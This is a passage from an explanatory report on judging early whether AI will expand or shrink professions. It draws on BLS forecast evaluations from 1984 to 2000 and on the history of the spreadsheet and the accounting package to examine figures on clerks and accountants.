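# How to tell early whether AI will expand or replace a profession: lessons from accounting, finance and design software

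## What augmentation and substitution mean for a job

When a new kind of software reaches a profession, students, employers and governments want to know within a few years whether the profession will grow, shrink, or change in pay and difficulty. Bookkeepers faced this question with the spreadsheet, bank tellers with the cash machine, and drafters with computer-aided design. Most office workers now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), and forecasts differ widely. *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares two of them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

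Most of that gap comes from different beliefs about how capable AI will become and how fast firms will adopt it. But some of the confusion in the wider debate comes from people using a few words loosely.

### Tasks, jobs and a piece of arithmetic

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as reconciling a bank statement. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, treat tasks as the building blocks of work, but concede that the concept is notional, since a task can be defined broadly or narrowly. An occupation is a class of jobs that official statisticians count together, such as drafters or the accounting clerks who record transactions, reconcile accounts and look for discrepancies. Automation means that software or a machine does a task that a person used to do. That alone does not show how the number of jobs will change.

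Two further terms do concern jobs. Substitution is the case where a technology lowers the demand for the workers of an occupation. Augmentation is the case where it raises that demand, or raises the value of their work. It is tempting to slide from automation to substitution as if the one entailed the other. An identity shows why it does not:

employment = amount of work done × labour per unit of work

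Suppose ten people process 1,000 invoices a week, and a new tool cuts the time per invoice by 25%. The work now needs only 7.5 people. But if the number of invoices rises by a third, to about 1,333, all ten are needed again, and any further growth means hiring. In general, when labour per unit falls by a fraction *s*, output must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment level. A 10% saving requires 11% more output, a 50% saving requires twice the output, and an 80% saving requires five times the output.

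Tools act on individual tasks, so the time saved on a whole job is usually much smaller than the saving the vendor advertises. Software that halves the time for a task taking up a fifth of the week saves a tenth of the week, and output has to grow by only 11% to fill the time saved.

The identity holds for every occupation in every year, so by itself it predicts nothing. Its two factors also depend on each other, because work that takes less labour costs less, and customers may then buy more of it (how much more depends on the price elasticity of demand). Labour per unit also depends on the unit chosen. Someone who used to build one version of a budget and now builds six uses far less labour per version, but perhaps no less per budget. The formula also counts the labour of only one occupation. If managers begin to type their own letters, typists' labour per letter falls to zero, although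 somebody still types the letters.

### What pushes the two factors up and down

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes three effects of technology on work. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over people's tasks, which lowers the labour needed per unit of output. The productivity effect occurs when automation makes production cheaper, so sales grow and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines, which returns work to labour.

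*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024), drawing on Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, argues that the worst technologies for workers are mediocre, "so-so" ones, because their productivity effect is small. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker still displaces the worker, but it saves too little to lower prices much and attract more customers. Automated checkout in shops is a common example. A much better machine may therefore do less harm to employment, as long as customers want more of what it helps to make.

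Farming shows why that proviso matters. Steam and then petrol engines made farmers much more productive, but people need only so much food, so farm employment collapsed. Deming and his co-authors think jobs in education and health care are safer, because people want more of both as they grow richer.

New tasks have mattered greatly over the long run. Electricians now install ethernet, fibre-optic cable and occupancy sensors, which requires training that nobody previously needed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work offsets displacement partly by creating new kinds of expertise, for which employers pay a premium. But some new jobs require little expertise. Amazon created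 more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and the pay was low because almost anyone could learn the work quickly.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo write that new tasks always raise the demand for labour, they mean labour in general. The new tasks may go to people in a different occupation from those who lost the old ones. The balance between the effects also changes over time. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

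### Jobs and pay can part company

The arithmetic so far has covered the number of jobs, but pay can move differently. When an electrician replaces a hand wire-stripper with an electric one, economists call the new tool "labour-augmenting" because it makes workers faster at tasks they already do. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that installers' wages still fall if the price of cable installation falls faster than output rises.

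An occupation affected by software can thus end up with more jobs and better pay, fewer jobs and worse pay, fewer but better-paid jobs, or more but worse-paid jobs. The two mixed outcomes are common enough to be worth illustrating with figures. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, two occupations full of routine tasks that computers could do. Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture slides on the same research, also titled *Expertise*, add proofreaders and taxi drivers.

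| Occupation (US, 1980 to 2018) | Jobs | Hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−31%) | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Other occupations, for comparison | +49% | +20% |

Autor and Thompson's explanation is that software automated different parts of the two jobs. Accounting clerks no longer had to do simple bookkeeping, so their work became mostly problem-solving, which fewer people can do. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tasks and left counting and stocking shelves, which almost anybody can do. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting figures, that clerks became so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping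 they wanted. Their model assumes this did not happen, so it cannot be used to test which explanation is right.

The taxi row also needs careful interpretation. Drivers' real pay rose, but it slipped relative to pay in other occupations. Speaking to MIT Sloan, Thompson attributes the change to satellite navigation, which made knowledge of the streets worthless. But ride-hailing apps spread in the same years and also made it easier to become a driver.

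Across 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson found that employment and wages both tended to rise in those that gained tasks. Data science is an extreme case. American statisticians did not recognise it as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 it had 246,000 workers with median earnings of $113,000.

Good examples of employment and wages falling together are harder to find in these data. Occupations that lost tasks did shrink, but their wages did not generally fall. Both could still fall in principle, since a robot that installs cable unaided would remove the installers' work and make their training useless in their next job. Translators may be heading this way. Their employment in the United States has declined modestly, and AI translation threatens to lower what their skill earns.

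The mixed outcomes don't fit a single label. For accounting clerks, technology was augmentation when measured by pay but looks like substitution when measured by headcount. Judging whether a technology is "good for" an occupation requires looking at both pay and headcount.

### A different "augmentation" in AI companies' reports

AI companies use "augmentation" in a different sense, to describe a style of using the tool. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with its Claude models into five types (directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning) and groups these as "automation" or "augmentation". A conversation counts as augmentation when the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback.

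An economist would need to know how many people the employer then keeps, which a record of conversations cannot show. If a clerk does the work of two by going back and forth with a chatbot all day, Anthropic would count that as augmentation, but if the firm lets the second clerk go, economists would call it substitution. In June, Anthropic (2026) observed that users stay more involved in conversations about higher-paid work, and inferred that the pattern looks "more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing". That is a reasonable guess about the person using the chatbot, but it is not evidence about whether their colleagues keep their jobs.

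### Whose job, and by when

A correct prediction about an occupation may still be wrong for people in it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case involving aircraft mechanics, who numbered 161,000 in the United States in 2024 and had median pay of $79,000. If an AI tool guided untrained helpers through each repair, airlines might even hire more people, and newcomers would get jobs that used to require long training, but certified mechanics would lose the extra pay that their training earned them. If the tool instead helped trained mechanics with diagnosis and paperwork, junior mechanics would gain most, and veterans might face competition for the difficult repairs. Neither tool exists in this form, but the two examples show how the same software can help some people in an occupation and hurt others.

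A profession, meaning a whole field such as accounting or office administration, is wider still. Deming and colleagues report that secretaries, typists and other front-office staff fell from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, while billing, financial and similar back-office clerks fell from 2% to 1.1%. Between 2013 and 2023, the country added four million managers and 3.5 million business and financial workers. They admit that some of this growth is relabelling, since a supervisor can become a "manager" without a change of duties. Still, office work as a field grew while the share of clerks fell. The secretaries did not simply move up into the growing occupations, since about two-thirds of people in management and business have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third in sales and administrative support.

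A task can spread through the economy while the occupation built around it shrinks. Summers gives the example of keyboards in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?*. Few people once used them, and now everybody does, but there are fewer people whose whole job is to use one.

People entering a profession may fare differently from those already in it. A firm that needs less labour can keep its current staff and stop hiring, so its headcount falls only as people leave. According to Transformer, some employers told the Federal Reserve that even modest use of AI would let them "skip a recruiting class of entry-level workers". Entry-level hiring is what matters to students, and the occupation's total headcount will be slow to reflect a drop in it.

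Deming and colleagues measured how fast the mix of American jobs changes. Their measure, churn, adds up how much the job share of each of about twenty occupational groups rose or fell over a decade. In a record going back to 1880, churn was highest from 1940 to 1970 and lowest from 1990 to 2017, despite the talk of robots in the later period. Even large shifts were slow. Farming employed more than 40% of workers in 1880 and lost about four percentage points a decade until 1970, when some 3% remained. New technology also spread slowly. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting by 1899, and electricity served only half of factory capacity in the early 1920s.

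On that record, a forecast can still be early decades after a technology is invented. Someone who studied electric factories in 1910 was three decades behind the invention but ahead of most of its effects. The same slowness makes employment counts a poor early signal, because a loss of four points a decade is 0.4 points a year, which a recession or a change in survey method can easily hide. Forecasters want a signal with a long lead time, meaning one they can measure years before the change in employment it points to.

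AI may not allow as much time to adjust as electricity did. Deming and his co-authors, writing in 2024, expected its effects to unfold over many decades, but they reasoned from technologies that required new machinery and often new buildings. Offices can use AI on the computers they already have. Averaging across broad occupational groups also hides some quick declines. Retail sales workers went from 7.5% of jobs to 5.7% in the ten years to 2023, and office and administrative support lost 12% of its share in one decade and 22% in the next. Churn over 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, though the pandemic makes that hard to interpret. The tools are also changing quickly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that most use of Claude had been conversation a year earlier, but that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks the software carries out as an agent. Forecasters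 who expect decades of warning may get only a few years, so they should look first at measures that change before headcount does, such as the hours and price per unit of work and whom firms are hiring.

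## How well early forecasts did, 1984 to 1995

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts American jobs, is one of the few job forecasters whose work is later checked. It forecasts employment by occupation about ten years ahead and compares the forecast with the outcome when the target year arrives. The most useful round for judging office software began in November 1985, when Silvestri and Lukasiewicz set out the bureau's expectations for 1995 in *Occupational employment projections*. Offices were then buying word processors and personal computers, banks were installing cash machines, and engineering firms were taking up computer-aided design (CAD). The forecasters knew about these changes and recorded the effects they expected. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997) checked the results, including those for 348 individual occupations, in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*.

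### How the bureau built a forecast

An occupation can grow because the industries that employ it grow, or because those industries use more of it relative to their other staff. The bureau forecast the two separately and multiplied them:

jobs in an occupation = the sum, over all industries, of (industry employment × staffing ratio)

A staffing ratio is the share of an industry's workforce that belongs to a given occupation. The bureau kept these ratios in a grid of 378 industries and more than 500 occupations. It used an economic model to project the size of each industry. It took the current ratios from surveys of employers, and analysts then adjusted them for new technology, changes in business practice (such as contracting out cleaning) and changes in what each industry sold.

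Silvestri and Lukasiewicz expected typists' share of employment to fall in almost every industry, but their total number to rise by 1%. Both can happen if industries grow fast enough. Suppose an industry employs a million people, of whom 5%, or 50,000, are typists. If its workforce grows by 20% while word processors cut the typists' share to 4.5%, it will employ 54,000 typists, 8% more than before.

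They were just as specific about other occupations. They expected cash machines and electronic transfers to slow the growth in bank teller jobs, which had been rapid for years. They thought CAD would make each drafter faster, but that firms needed more drawings and would also use the new equipment to improve them, which would "prevent a decline" in drafting jobs. They also foresaw that managers with desktop computers would do some of the work they used to give to support staff.

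Turning such arguments into numbers was harder. The bureau gave its analysts a scale in which a "small" change in a staffing ratio meant 1 to 4%, a "moderate" one 5 to 9%, a "significant" one 10 to 20%, and a "very significant" one 20% or more. So an analyst who expected a technology to have a significant effect over eleven years could cut the ratio by at most a fifth.

### Forecast against outcome

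The percentages below differ a little from those the bureau printed in 1985, because some of the surveys behind the original 1984 figures still used the classification of occupations from before the bureau's 1983 revision. The evaluators rebuilt the 1984 base on consistent definitions, applied the original percentage changes in staffing ratios to it, and kept the original industry forecasts. The correction was large for programmers, raising the 1984 base from 341,000 to 440,000 and the forecast growth from 72% to 78%.

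| Occupation (US) | Jobs in 1984 | Forecast change to 1995 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 902,000 | +34.5% | +9.8% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2,019,000 | +6.9% | +9.8% |
| Bank tellers | 497,000 | +5.1% | +9.7% |
| Drafters | 326,000 | +12.7% | −3.5% |
| Designers | 198,000 | +27.7% | +55.5% |
| Typists and word processors | 922,000 | +3.5% | −28.1% |
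| Computer programmers | 440,000 | +77.6% | +26.9% |
| Computer systems analysts, engineers and scientists | 306,000 | +64.4% | +180.8% |
| Underwriters | 90,000 | +24.1% | +7.4% |
| All occupations | 106,729,000 | +15.0% | +21.8% |

The bureau got the direction right for seven of the nine occupations in the table, and its forecasts for bookkeeping clerks and tellers were close. It also forecast 10.5% growth for secretaries, who are not in the table, and their employment grew 11.6%. But the forecasts were sometimes a poor guide to choosing between careers. The bureau expected employment of accountants to grow five times as fast as that of bookkeeping clerks, and the two grew at the same rate.

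The two computing occupations together had 746,000 workers in 1984. The bureau expected 1,285,000 by 1995, and the actual figure was 1,419,000, so the combined forecast was only 9% too low. But the bureau got the split between the two occupations badly wrong and misjudged which would gain more. It had expected cheaper and easier computers to raise demand for programmers in every industry. Fullerton and colleagues found that the same improvements let users, other computer staff and software take over many tasks that only programmers had done.

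The forecast of typists' jobs in 1995 was too high by more than 290,000 because analysts did not foresee when the decline in typists' share of employment would speed up. They assumed that a very large number of firms already had word-processing equipment, so they expected no faster decline.

### Scoring the forecasts

The bureau correctly forecast whether employment would grow or shrink in 252 of the 348 occupations, or 72%. It foresaw growth in 215 of the 231 that grew between 1984 and 1995, but decline in only 37 of the 117 that shrank. Forecasting growth for every occupation would have been right for 231 of them, or 66%, which is 21 fewer than the bureau got right using surveys, modelling and expert judgment.

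The bureau's forecasts of decline were much more informative than its forecasts of growth, which the overall score doesn't show. Of the 53 occupations it expected to shrink or stand still, 37 (70%) shrank and 16 grew, whereas only 34% of all occupations shrank. Of the 295 it expected to grow, 80 (27%) shrank. A student who read a forecast of growth in 1985 could lower their estimate of the odds of decline only from about one in three to about one in four.

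Many of the declines the bureau missed had little to do with misjudged technology. Most were in manufacturing, where the bureau expected employment to rise but defence cuts, fast-growing imports and the outsourcing of services reduced it. Employment of electrical and electronics engineers, for example, fell 11%, although the bureau had forecast 52% growth.

On average, the forecasts missed actual 1995 employment by about 24%. The average error was 12% for occupations with more than 500,000 workers and 29% for those with fewer than 100,000, so a forecast for a small specialism deserves much less trust than one for a large occupation such as secretaries. The forecasts also clustered too closely around average growth, and more occupations grew rapidly or shrank than predicted. The bureau recognised this caution as a fault in its method and later widened the scale its analysts used, so that a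 "small" change in a staffing ratio meant 10% and a "very significant" one meant 50% or more.

How large an error is tolerable depends on the decision. Fullerton and colleagues include a sensible test, which is whether a perfect forecast would have led to the same choice. Someone who trained as an accountant expecting 35% growth might well have done the same if they had expected 10%. Hardly anyone would have trained as a typist knowing that more than a quarter of the jobs would disappear.

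### Which half of the sum went wrong

Each forecast multiplies industry employment by a staffing ratio, so the evaluators ran two simulations to find out which factor had caused the errors. The first used the industries' actual 1995 employment with the forecast staffing ratios, so any remaining error came from the ratios. The second used the actual staffing ratios with the forecast industry employment.

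| Occupation | Miss in the actual forecast | Miss with only the staffing ratios wrong | Miss with only industry employment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 22.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Underwriters | 15.6% | 19.4% | 1.3% |
| Computer programmers | 40.0% | 46.2% | 3.3% |
| Computer systems analysts, engineers and scientists | 41.5% | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Typists and word processors | 44.0% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
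| Drafters | 16.8% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| Bank tellers | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.7% |

The bureau correctly forecast the growth of the industries that employed accountants but overestimated how many accountants those industries would employ. It made the same error for underwriters, programmers and typists. For drafters, it misjudged industry growth but was nearly right about how CAD would change their share of the workforce by 1995. Combining its forecast of that share with each industry's actual growth gives a figure within 3.4% of the true number of drafters.

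The teller forecast was close partly by luck, because two errors mostly cancelled out. The bureau must have expected tellers' share of bank staff to fall further than it did, and banks to add more staff than they did. The simulations do not give the direction of each error, but only this combination comes near the total. A later section explains what happened to bank tellers.

Across all occupations, weighted by size, wrong staffing ratios alone produced an average error of 7.7%, somewhat more than the 5.6% from wrong industry forecasts alone.

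That makes the staffing ratio hard to predict, but it is much easier to observe. In 1985 an analyst had to guess typists' share of employment ten years ahead. By 1990 the analyst could have used the bureau's survey of employers, which ran on a three-year cycle, to see how far that share had already moved. The ratio also responds to technology sooner than the number of jobs does. In the invented industry above, typists' share was falling while their headcount was still rising.

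Employment of accountants, bookkeeping clerks and tellers grew by just under 10% in each occupation between 1984 and 1995, while total employment grew by 21.8%, so each occupation's share of American jobs fell by about a tenth. The bureau's next evaluation, *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003), followed the same three occupations over an overlapping period. The number of clerks fell by 5.6%, but the number of tellers grew by 6.2% and the number of accountants by 13.1%. In this rough check, a falling share of jobs preceded a falling headcount in one of the three occupations.

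An occupation's share of national employment is a crude measure, because it also falls when the occupation's industry grows slowly. Its share of jobs within that industry, such as tellers as a share of bank staff, separates slow industry growth from changes in staffing within the industry.

### The same test in other decades

A single decade may have been unusually easy or hard to forecast, so it helps to compare the rounds before and after. In *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (1982), Carey and Kasunic checked forecasts made at the start of the 1970s. Because definitions had changed, they could compare only 64 occupations, while Alpert and Auyer had 338.

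| Forecast period | Occupations compared | Direction right | Right if one always forecast growth | Declines foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–80 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 46 (72%) | 6 of 18 |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 252 (72%) | 231 (66%) | 37 of 117 |
| 1988–2000 | 338 | 234 (69%) | 232 (69%) | 32 of 106 |

In the last round, the bureau's advantage over the know-nothing rule shrank to two occupations. In every round, it missed between 67% and 70% of the occupations that went on to shrink (last column). Its predictions of decline also became somewhat less reliable. Of the 51 occupations it classed as "declining" for 1988 to 2000, only 25 declined.

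In the first of these rounds, the bureau expected the number of bank tellers to grow by 50% in the 1970s, from 225,000 to 337,000. It grew by 125%, to 506,000, mainly because banking expanded much faster than expected. The bureau expected the number of telephone operators to grow by 14%, but it fell by 29% because telephone companies cut operators' share of their staff faster than the bureau had foreseen. Carey and Kasunic also reran the forecasts with staffing ratios held at their 1970 levels. Half of the 64 forecasts got better and half got worse. The average error was 22.9%, against 22.4% for the real forecasts, so the analysts' work on staffing ratios had added almost no accuracy in that round.

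By the end of the 1980s the bureau was forecasting a 6% decline in typists by 2000, but their numbers fell by 51%. It expected secretaries outside law and medicine to grow by 13%, and they shrank by 2%. It forecast 29% growth for underwriters, but their numbers fell by 6%, and staffing ratios again caused most of the error. It forecast 12% growth for drafters, but their numbers fell by 7%. This time staffing ratios caused more of the drafter error than industry forecasts did. The staffing ratios alone would have produced a miss of 25%, against 6% for industry employment. The judgment about CAD, which had been right until 1995, was wrong in the later forecast.

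Alpert and Auyer found that the bureau overestimated the effect of automation on manual workers and in shops. It expected bar-code readers to hold the growth in cashiers' jobs to 13%, but those jobs grew by 42%. It expected machines to cut hand-packing jobs by 12%, but those jobs grew by 60%. In offices, the bureau underestimated the effect of automation, so forecasters cannot correct a forecast simply by doubling the expected effect of the technology.

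In that round, errors came mainly from staffing ratios for 54% of the occupations, mainly from industry forecasts for 21%, and about equally from both for the remaining 25%. This is stronger support for watching staffing ratios than the 1984–95 round gave.

### Would a simple trend have done better?

A rule that always forecasts growth is easy to beat. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) compares the bureau's projections with harder competitors, "naive" forecasts that mechanically use only past data. For nine broad groups of occupations, such as managers or service workers, the bureau's average error was 5.9%, compared with 13.8% for a naive forecast that each group would repeat its 1976–88 growth.

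Changed definitions ruled out that comparison for the 338 detailed occupations. Stekler and Thomas instead compared the bureau's forecasts with the assumption that every occupation would keep its 1988 share of all jobs. They measured the percentage of jobs that would have to move between occupations to turn the forecast mix into the actual one, which was 7.6% for the bureau and 8.4% for the assumption of no change. The bureau's forecasts did contain some information, since 32 of the 67 occupations it expected to grow fastest finished in the fastest-growing fifth, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But at the level of individual occupations, which matters most to someone choosing a career, the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than assuming no change.

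Extending past trends can be more accurate still. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, examined earlier forecasts, made in 1981 for 1990, when the bureau had little survey history and held most staffing ratios constant. They extended the 1972 to 1980 trend in the employment share of each of twelve broad groups to 1989. The average error was 6.5%, about half that of the bureau's forecasts. For the 1970s, Carey and Kasunic found that a straight line through past employment was closer than the bureau's forecast for 46 of the 64 occupations, but it missed a few so widely that its average error, weighted by occupation size, was slightly worse.

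This seems to conflict with the finding that adjusting the staffing ratios for the 1970s was no better than freezing them. The difference is probably due to the data. The bureau had taken most of those ratios from the 1950 and 1960 censuses, so the trends were old before the forecast began, while Bishop and Carter had annual figures up to 1980 and much larger groups. A trend in a staffing ratio seems worth following if the measurements are recent and the occupation is large enough to measure well.

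Extrapolating even a well-measured trend fails when the technology has barely arrived. Bishop and Carter's extrapolation missed the slowdown in clerical jobs during the 1980s. They point out that businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by the end of 1980, too few to have affected past employment much. The bureau had the same problem with travel agents. It expected their number to grow by 54% between 1988 and 2000 because people would travel more. People did travel more, but they began to book their trips online, and the number of agents fell by 6%. In 1988 there was no trend in online booking to extend. With a tool that new, a forecaster has to ask which tasks the tool could take over and who would then do them.

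## Choosing the occupation and the baseline: the spreadsheet case

Before asking which tasks a new tool could take over, a forecaster has to decide which workers to count, from what year, and in which statistics. Accounting is a useful example because people who expect AI to create office jobs often cite the spreadsheet as a precedent. They disagree widely about how many accountants it created, and some leave clerks out of the count.

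### What the software replaced

A paper spreadsheet was a two-page spread of a ledger, ruled into rows and columns, with perhaps a row for rent and a column for March. Someone added up the rows and columns and copied the totals onto larger master sheets, so changing one figure meant redoing every total that depended on it. In *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), Boston accountant Allen Sneider says a single tweak could take a day of erasing and re-adding. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) describes Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, most of them small businesses. If a client asked what would happen at an interest rate of 18% instead of 15%, Jackson reworked every figure on a hand calculator, and an employee checked the results.

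VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote for the Apple II computer, went on sale in October 1979. When the user changed one number, the program recalculated all the others. Jackson said that 20 hours of work now took 15 minutes. He would have had to do eighty times as much work to fill the same hours. Demand grew, though nobody measured by how much. Frankston told Levy that people who used to guess now felt obliged to "run the numbers", and managers who had made do with quarterly figures began to ask for weekly or daily ones.

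Lotus 1-2-3 soon followed for the IBM PC. It handled larger models, drew graphs and let users automate repeated steps. Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984. Microsoft's Excel later displaced Lotus. By the time Lacher (1997) introduced accountants to the latest versions in *The Power of Spreadsheets*, a spreadsheet could import records from an accounting system, regroup sales by product or territory, and run small programs that users wrote.

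Most of this was not bookkeepers' work. A spreadsheet speeds up a clerk's adding, but somebody still has to enter each receipt and match bills with payments. The bigger change for clerks came with integrated accounting packages, which combined the ledger with payroll and stock records. Lawrie Holmes, writing for the accountants' association ACCA, dates the growth of products such as Sage and QuickBooks to the 1990s. Online versions followed after 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2004 career guide, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, described posting to ledgers by hand as becoming obsolete. Tax software works out a return from the user's answers, a task that had mostly belonged to accountants and tax preparers.

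The accounting package is at least as plausible a cause of what happened to clerks after 1979 as the spreadsheet, although people usually attribute all of it to the spreadsheet. The accounting package arrived more than a decade after the spreadsheet.

### Testing the 400,000 and the 600,000

The best-known figures are that the United States lost 400,000 accounting clerks after 1980 and gained 600,000 accountants. They come from NPR's podcast Planet Money. Its spreadsheet episode first ran in 2015, and the radio station WUSF carries it as *Episode 606* (2017). Goldstein gave no numbers in a short radio version from February 2015, saying only that software replaced many clerks while accountants' jobs increased. The economist Tim Harford gave both figures, crediting Planet Money, in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

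Harford did not name the survey behind them, but they can be checked against three official counts. The first is the census, together with the Census Bureau's later annual survey, which Autor and Thompson converted to a single set of occupations. The second is the monthly household survey, which asks people about their own jobs and those of their family and counts each person once. The third is the count of jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its forecasts and its career guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. It relies mainly on employers' answers and counts a bookkeeper with two part-time jobs twice.

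The household figures below come from the US Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1999) and, for 1995, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin*. The latest job counts come from two BLS *Handbook* entries, *Accountants and Auditors* and *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (2026 edition).

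| Count | Accountants and auditors | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Census (people) | not compared here | 1.62 million (1980), 1.11 million (2018) |
| Household survey (people) | 1.11 million (1983), 1.53 million (1995), 1.62 million (1998) | 1.78 million (1995) |
| Bureau's job count | 0.90 million (1984), 0.99 million (1995), 1.45 million (2021), 1.58 million (2024) | 2.02 million (1984), 2.22 million (1995), about 2 million (2002), 1.73 million (2016), 1.53 million (2025) |

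Both numbers in the claim are roughly right, though the size of each change depends on the end year. The census figures show 510,000 fewer clerks in 2018 than in 1980. In the job count, the drop in clerks since 1984 was 487,000 by 2025 but only about 290,000 by 2016, soon after the podcast. Accountants' jobs rose by 548,000 between 1984 and 2021 and by 678,000 between 1984 and 2024.

Accounting and bookkeeping together had 2.92 million jobs in 1984, 3.21 million in 1995 and about 3.11 million in 2024–25. That is growth of 7% in forty years, while total American employment grew by 22% between 1984 and 1995 alone. The two occupations therefore shrank relative to the rest of the workforce, and their net gain of about 200,000 jobs does not show that the spreadsheet added jobs to the profession. The mix also changed, with accountants rising from 31% to 51% of the combined total.

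Employers can cut the number of jobs in an occupation without laying off as many people. Harford wrote that spreadsheet programs put hundreds of thousands of clerks "out of work", but occupations usually shrink with fewer layoffs than that phrase suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clerks' jobs to fall by 85,600 between 2025 and 2035, or roughly 8,600 a year. It also expects 144,100 openings a year as clerks retire or change occupation. Employers could produce the whole decline by leaving about one vacated job in eighteen unfilled.

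Clerks' pay, by contrast, rose 39% after inflation, Autor and Thompson found, but more demanding work may not explain the whole increase. Part of it could have come from the lowest-paid clerks leaving, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise. In May 2025 the median clerk earned $50,670 a year, almost the same as the median American worker ($50,980) and far less than the median accountant ($83,680).

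### How accountants came to have "quadrupled"

A much larger figure has circulated since the spring of 2026. In *The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans*, Maksymov (2026) states that the number of American accountants quadrupled between 1980 and 2022. Maksymov presents this as the cleanest modern test of the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used, and expects AI to enlarge finance work in the same way. The columnist Ezra Klein repeated the figure in The New York Times, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*.

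The official counts rule out a 300% increase in accountants since 1980. Even the highest recent one, a household count of just over 1.9 million before the pandemic, would imply fewer than half a million accountants in 1980. The household survey found 1.1 million in 1983, so the number would have had to more than double in three years that included a deep recession. The job count grew by 75% between 1984 and 2024, far less than 300%. Perhaps the 1980 figure in the comparison covered a narrower group, such as accountants in public practice, but that is a guess.

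Klein's version also switches occupations partway through. The column rebuts a prediction of mass unemployment among bookkeepers by pointing out that the number of accountants grew. Accountants can grow in number while bookkeepers lose jobs, and on these figures the prediction for bookkeepers was partly right, though slow to come true.

Apollo's *Excel and Jevons Paradox* (2026), a note from the investment firm's chief economist, starts its comparison with Excel 5.0 in 1993 and concludes that the result was "more accountants, not fewer". That is correct for accountants, but they had been using spreadsheets for more than a decade by then, so the comparison has no year without the technology. The note also does not mention clerks.

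### When the two occupations parted

The bureau's job counts showed no split between clerks and accountants until the evaluation after 1995, which covered 1988 to 2000 and showed the number of clerks falling while the number of accountants grew. In 1995, sixteen years after VisiCalc, the count showed that both occupations had grown at the same rate since 1984, and more slowly than total employment. An analyst would naturally have concluded then that the spreadsheet had slowed both a little, relative to other work, and favoured neither.

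The number of clerks must therefore have peaked in the late 1980s or the 1990s, most likely in the mid-1990s, given the job count for 1995. The decline after that was slow, averaging about 1% a year from 2002 to 2016 and 1.3% a year from 2016 to 2025. This timing fits the spread of accounting packages better than the spread of VisiCalc, although matching dates are weak evidence of cause. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* also points to integrated software as the reason the wider group of financial clerks lost 10.3% of its jobs between 2012–16 and 2017–21.

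The bureau underestimated the decline even when it was well under way. Its forecast for 2016 to 2026, still available on a careers site under the title *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, was a loss of 23,500 jobs, or 1%. By 2025 the number of jobs had fallen by 198,000. Revisions to the bureau's methods may explain some of that drop, but hardly most of it.

The analyst of 1995 would have reached a different answer using the household survey. It showed 38% more accountants than in 1983, while total employment in the same survey had grown by 24%. Accountants had therefore gained ground on other workers in the household survey, although they had lost ground in the other official series.

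The surveys probably disagree because they draw the line between accountants and clerks in different places. In 1995 the household survey found about 540,000 more accountants than the job count and 440,000 fewer clerks. But the two occupations together came to 3.30 million in the household survey and 3.21 million in the job count, a difference of 3%. Several hundred thousand people apparently told interviewers they were accountants when their employers would have listed them as bookkeepers. The totals could be this close partly by luck, since one survey counts people and the other counts jobs. Still, the comparison suggests that the boundary between the two titles is much less certain than the size of the field.

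### What else moved the numbers

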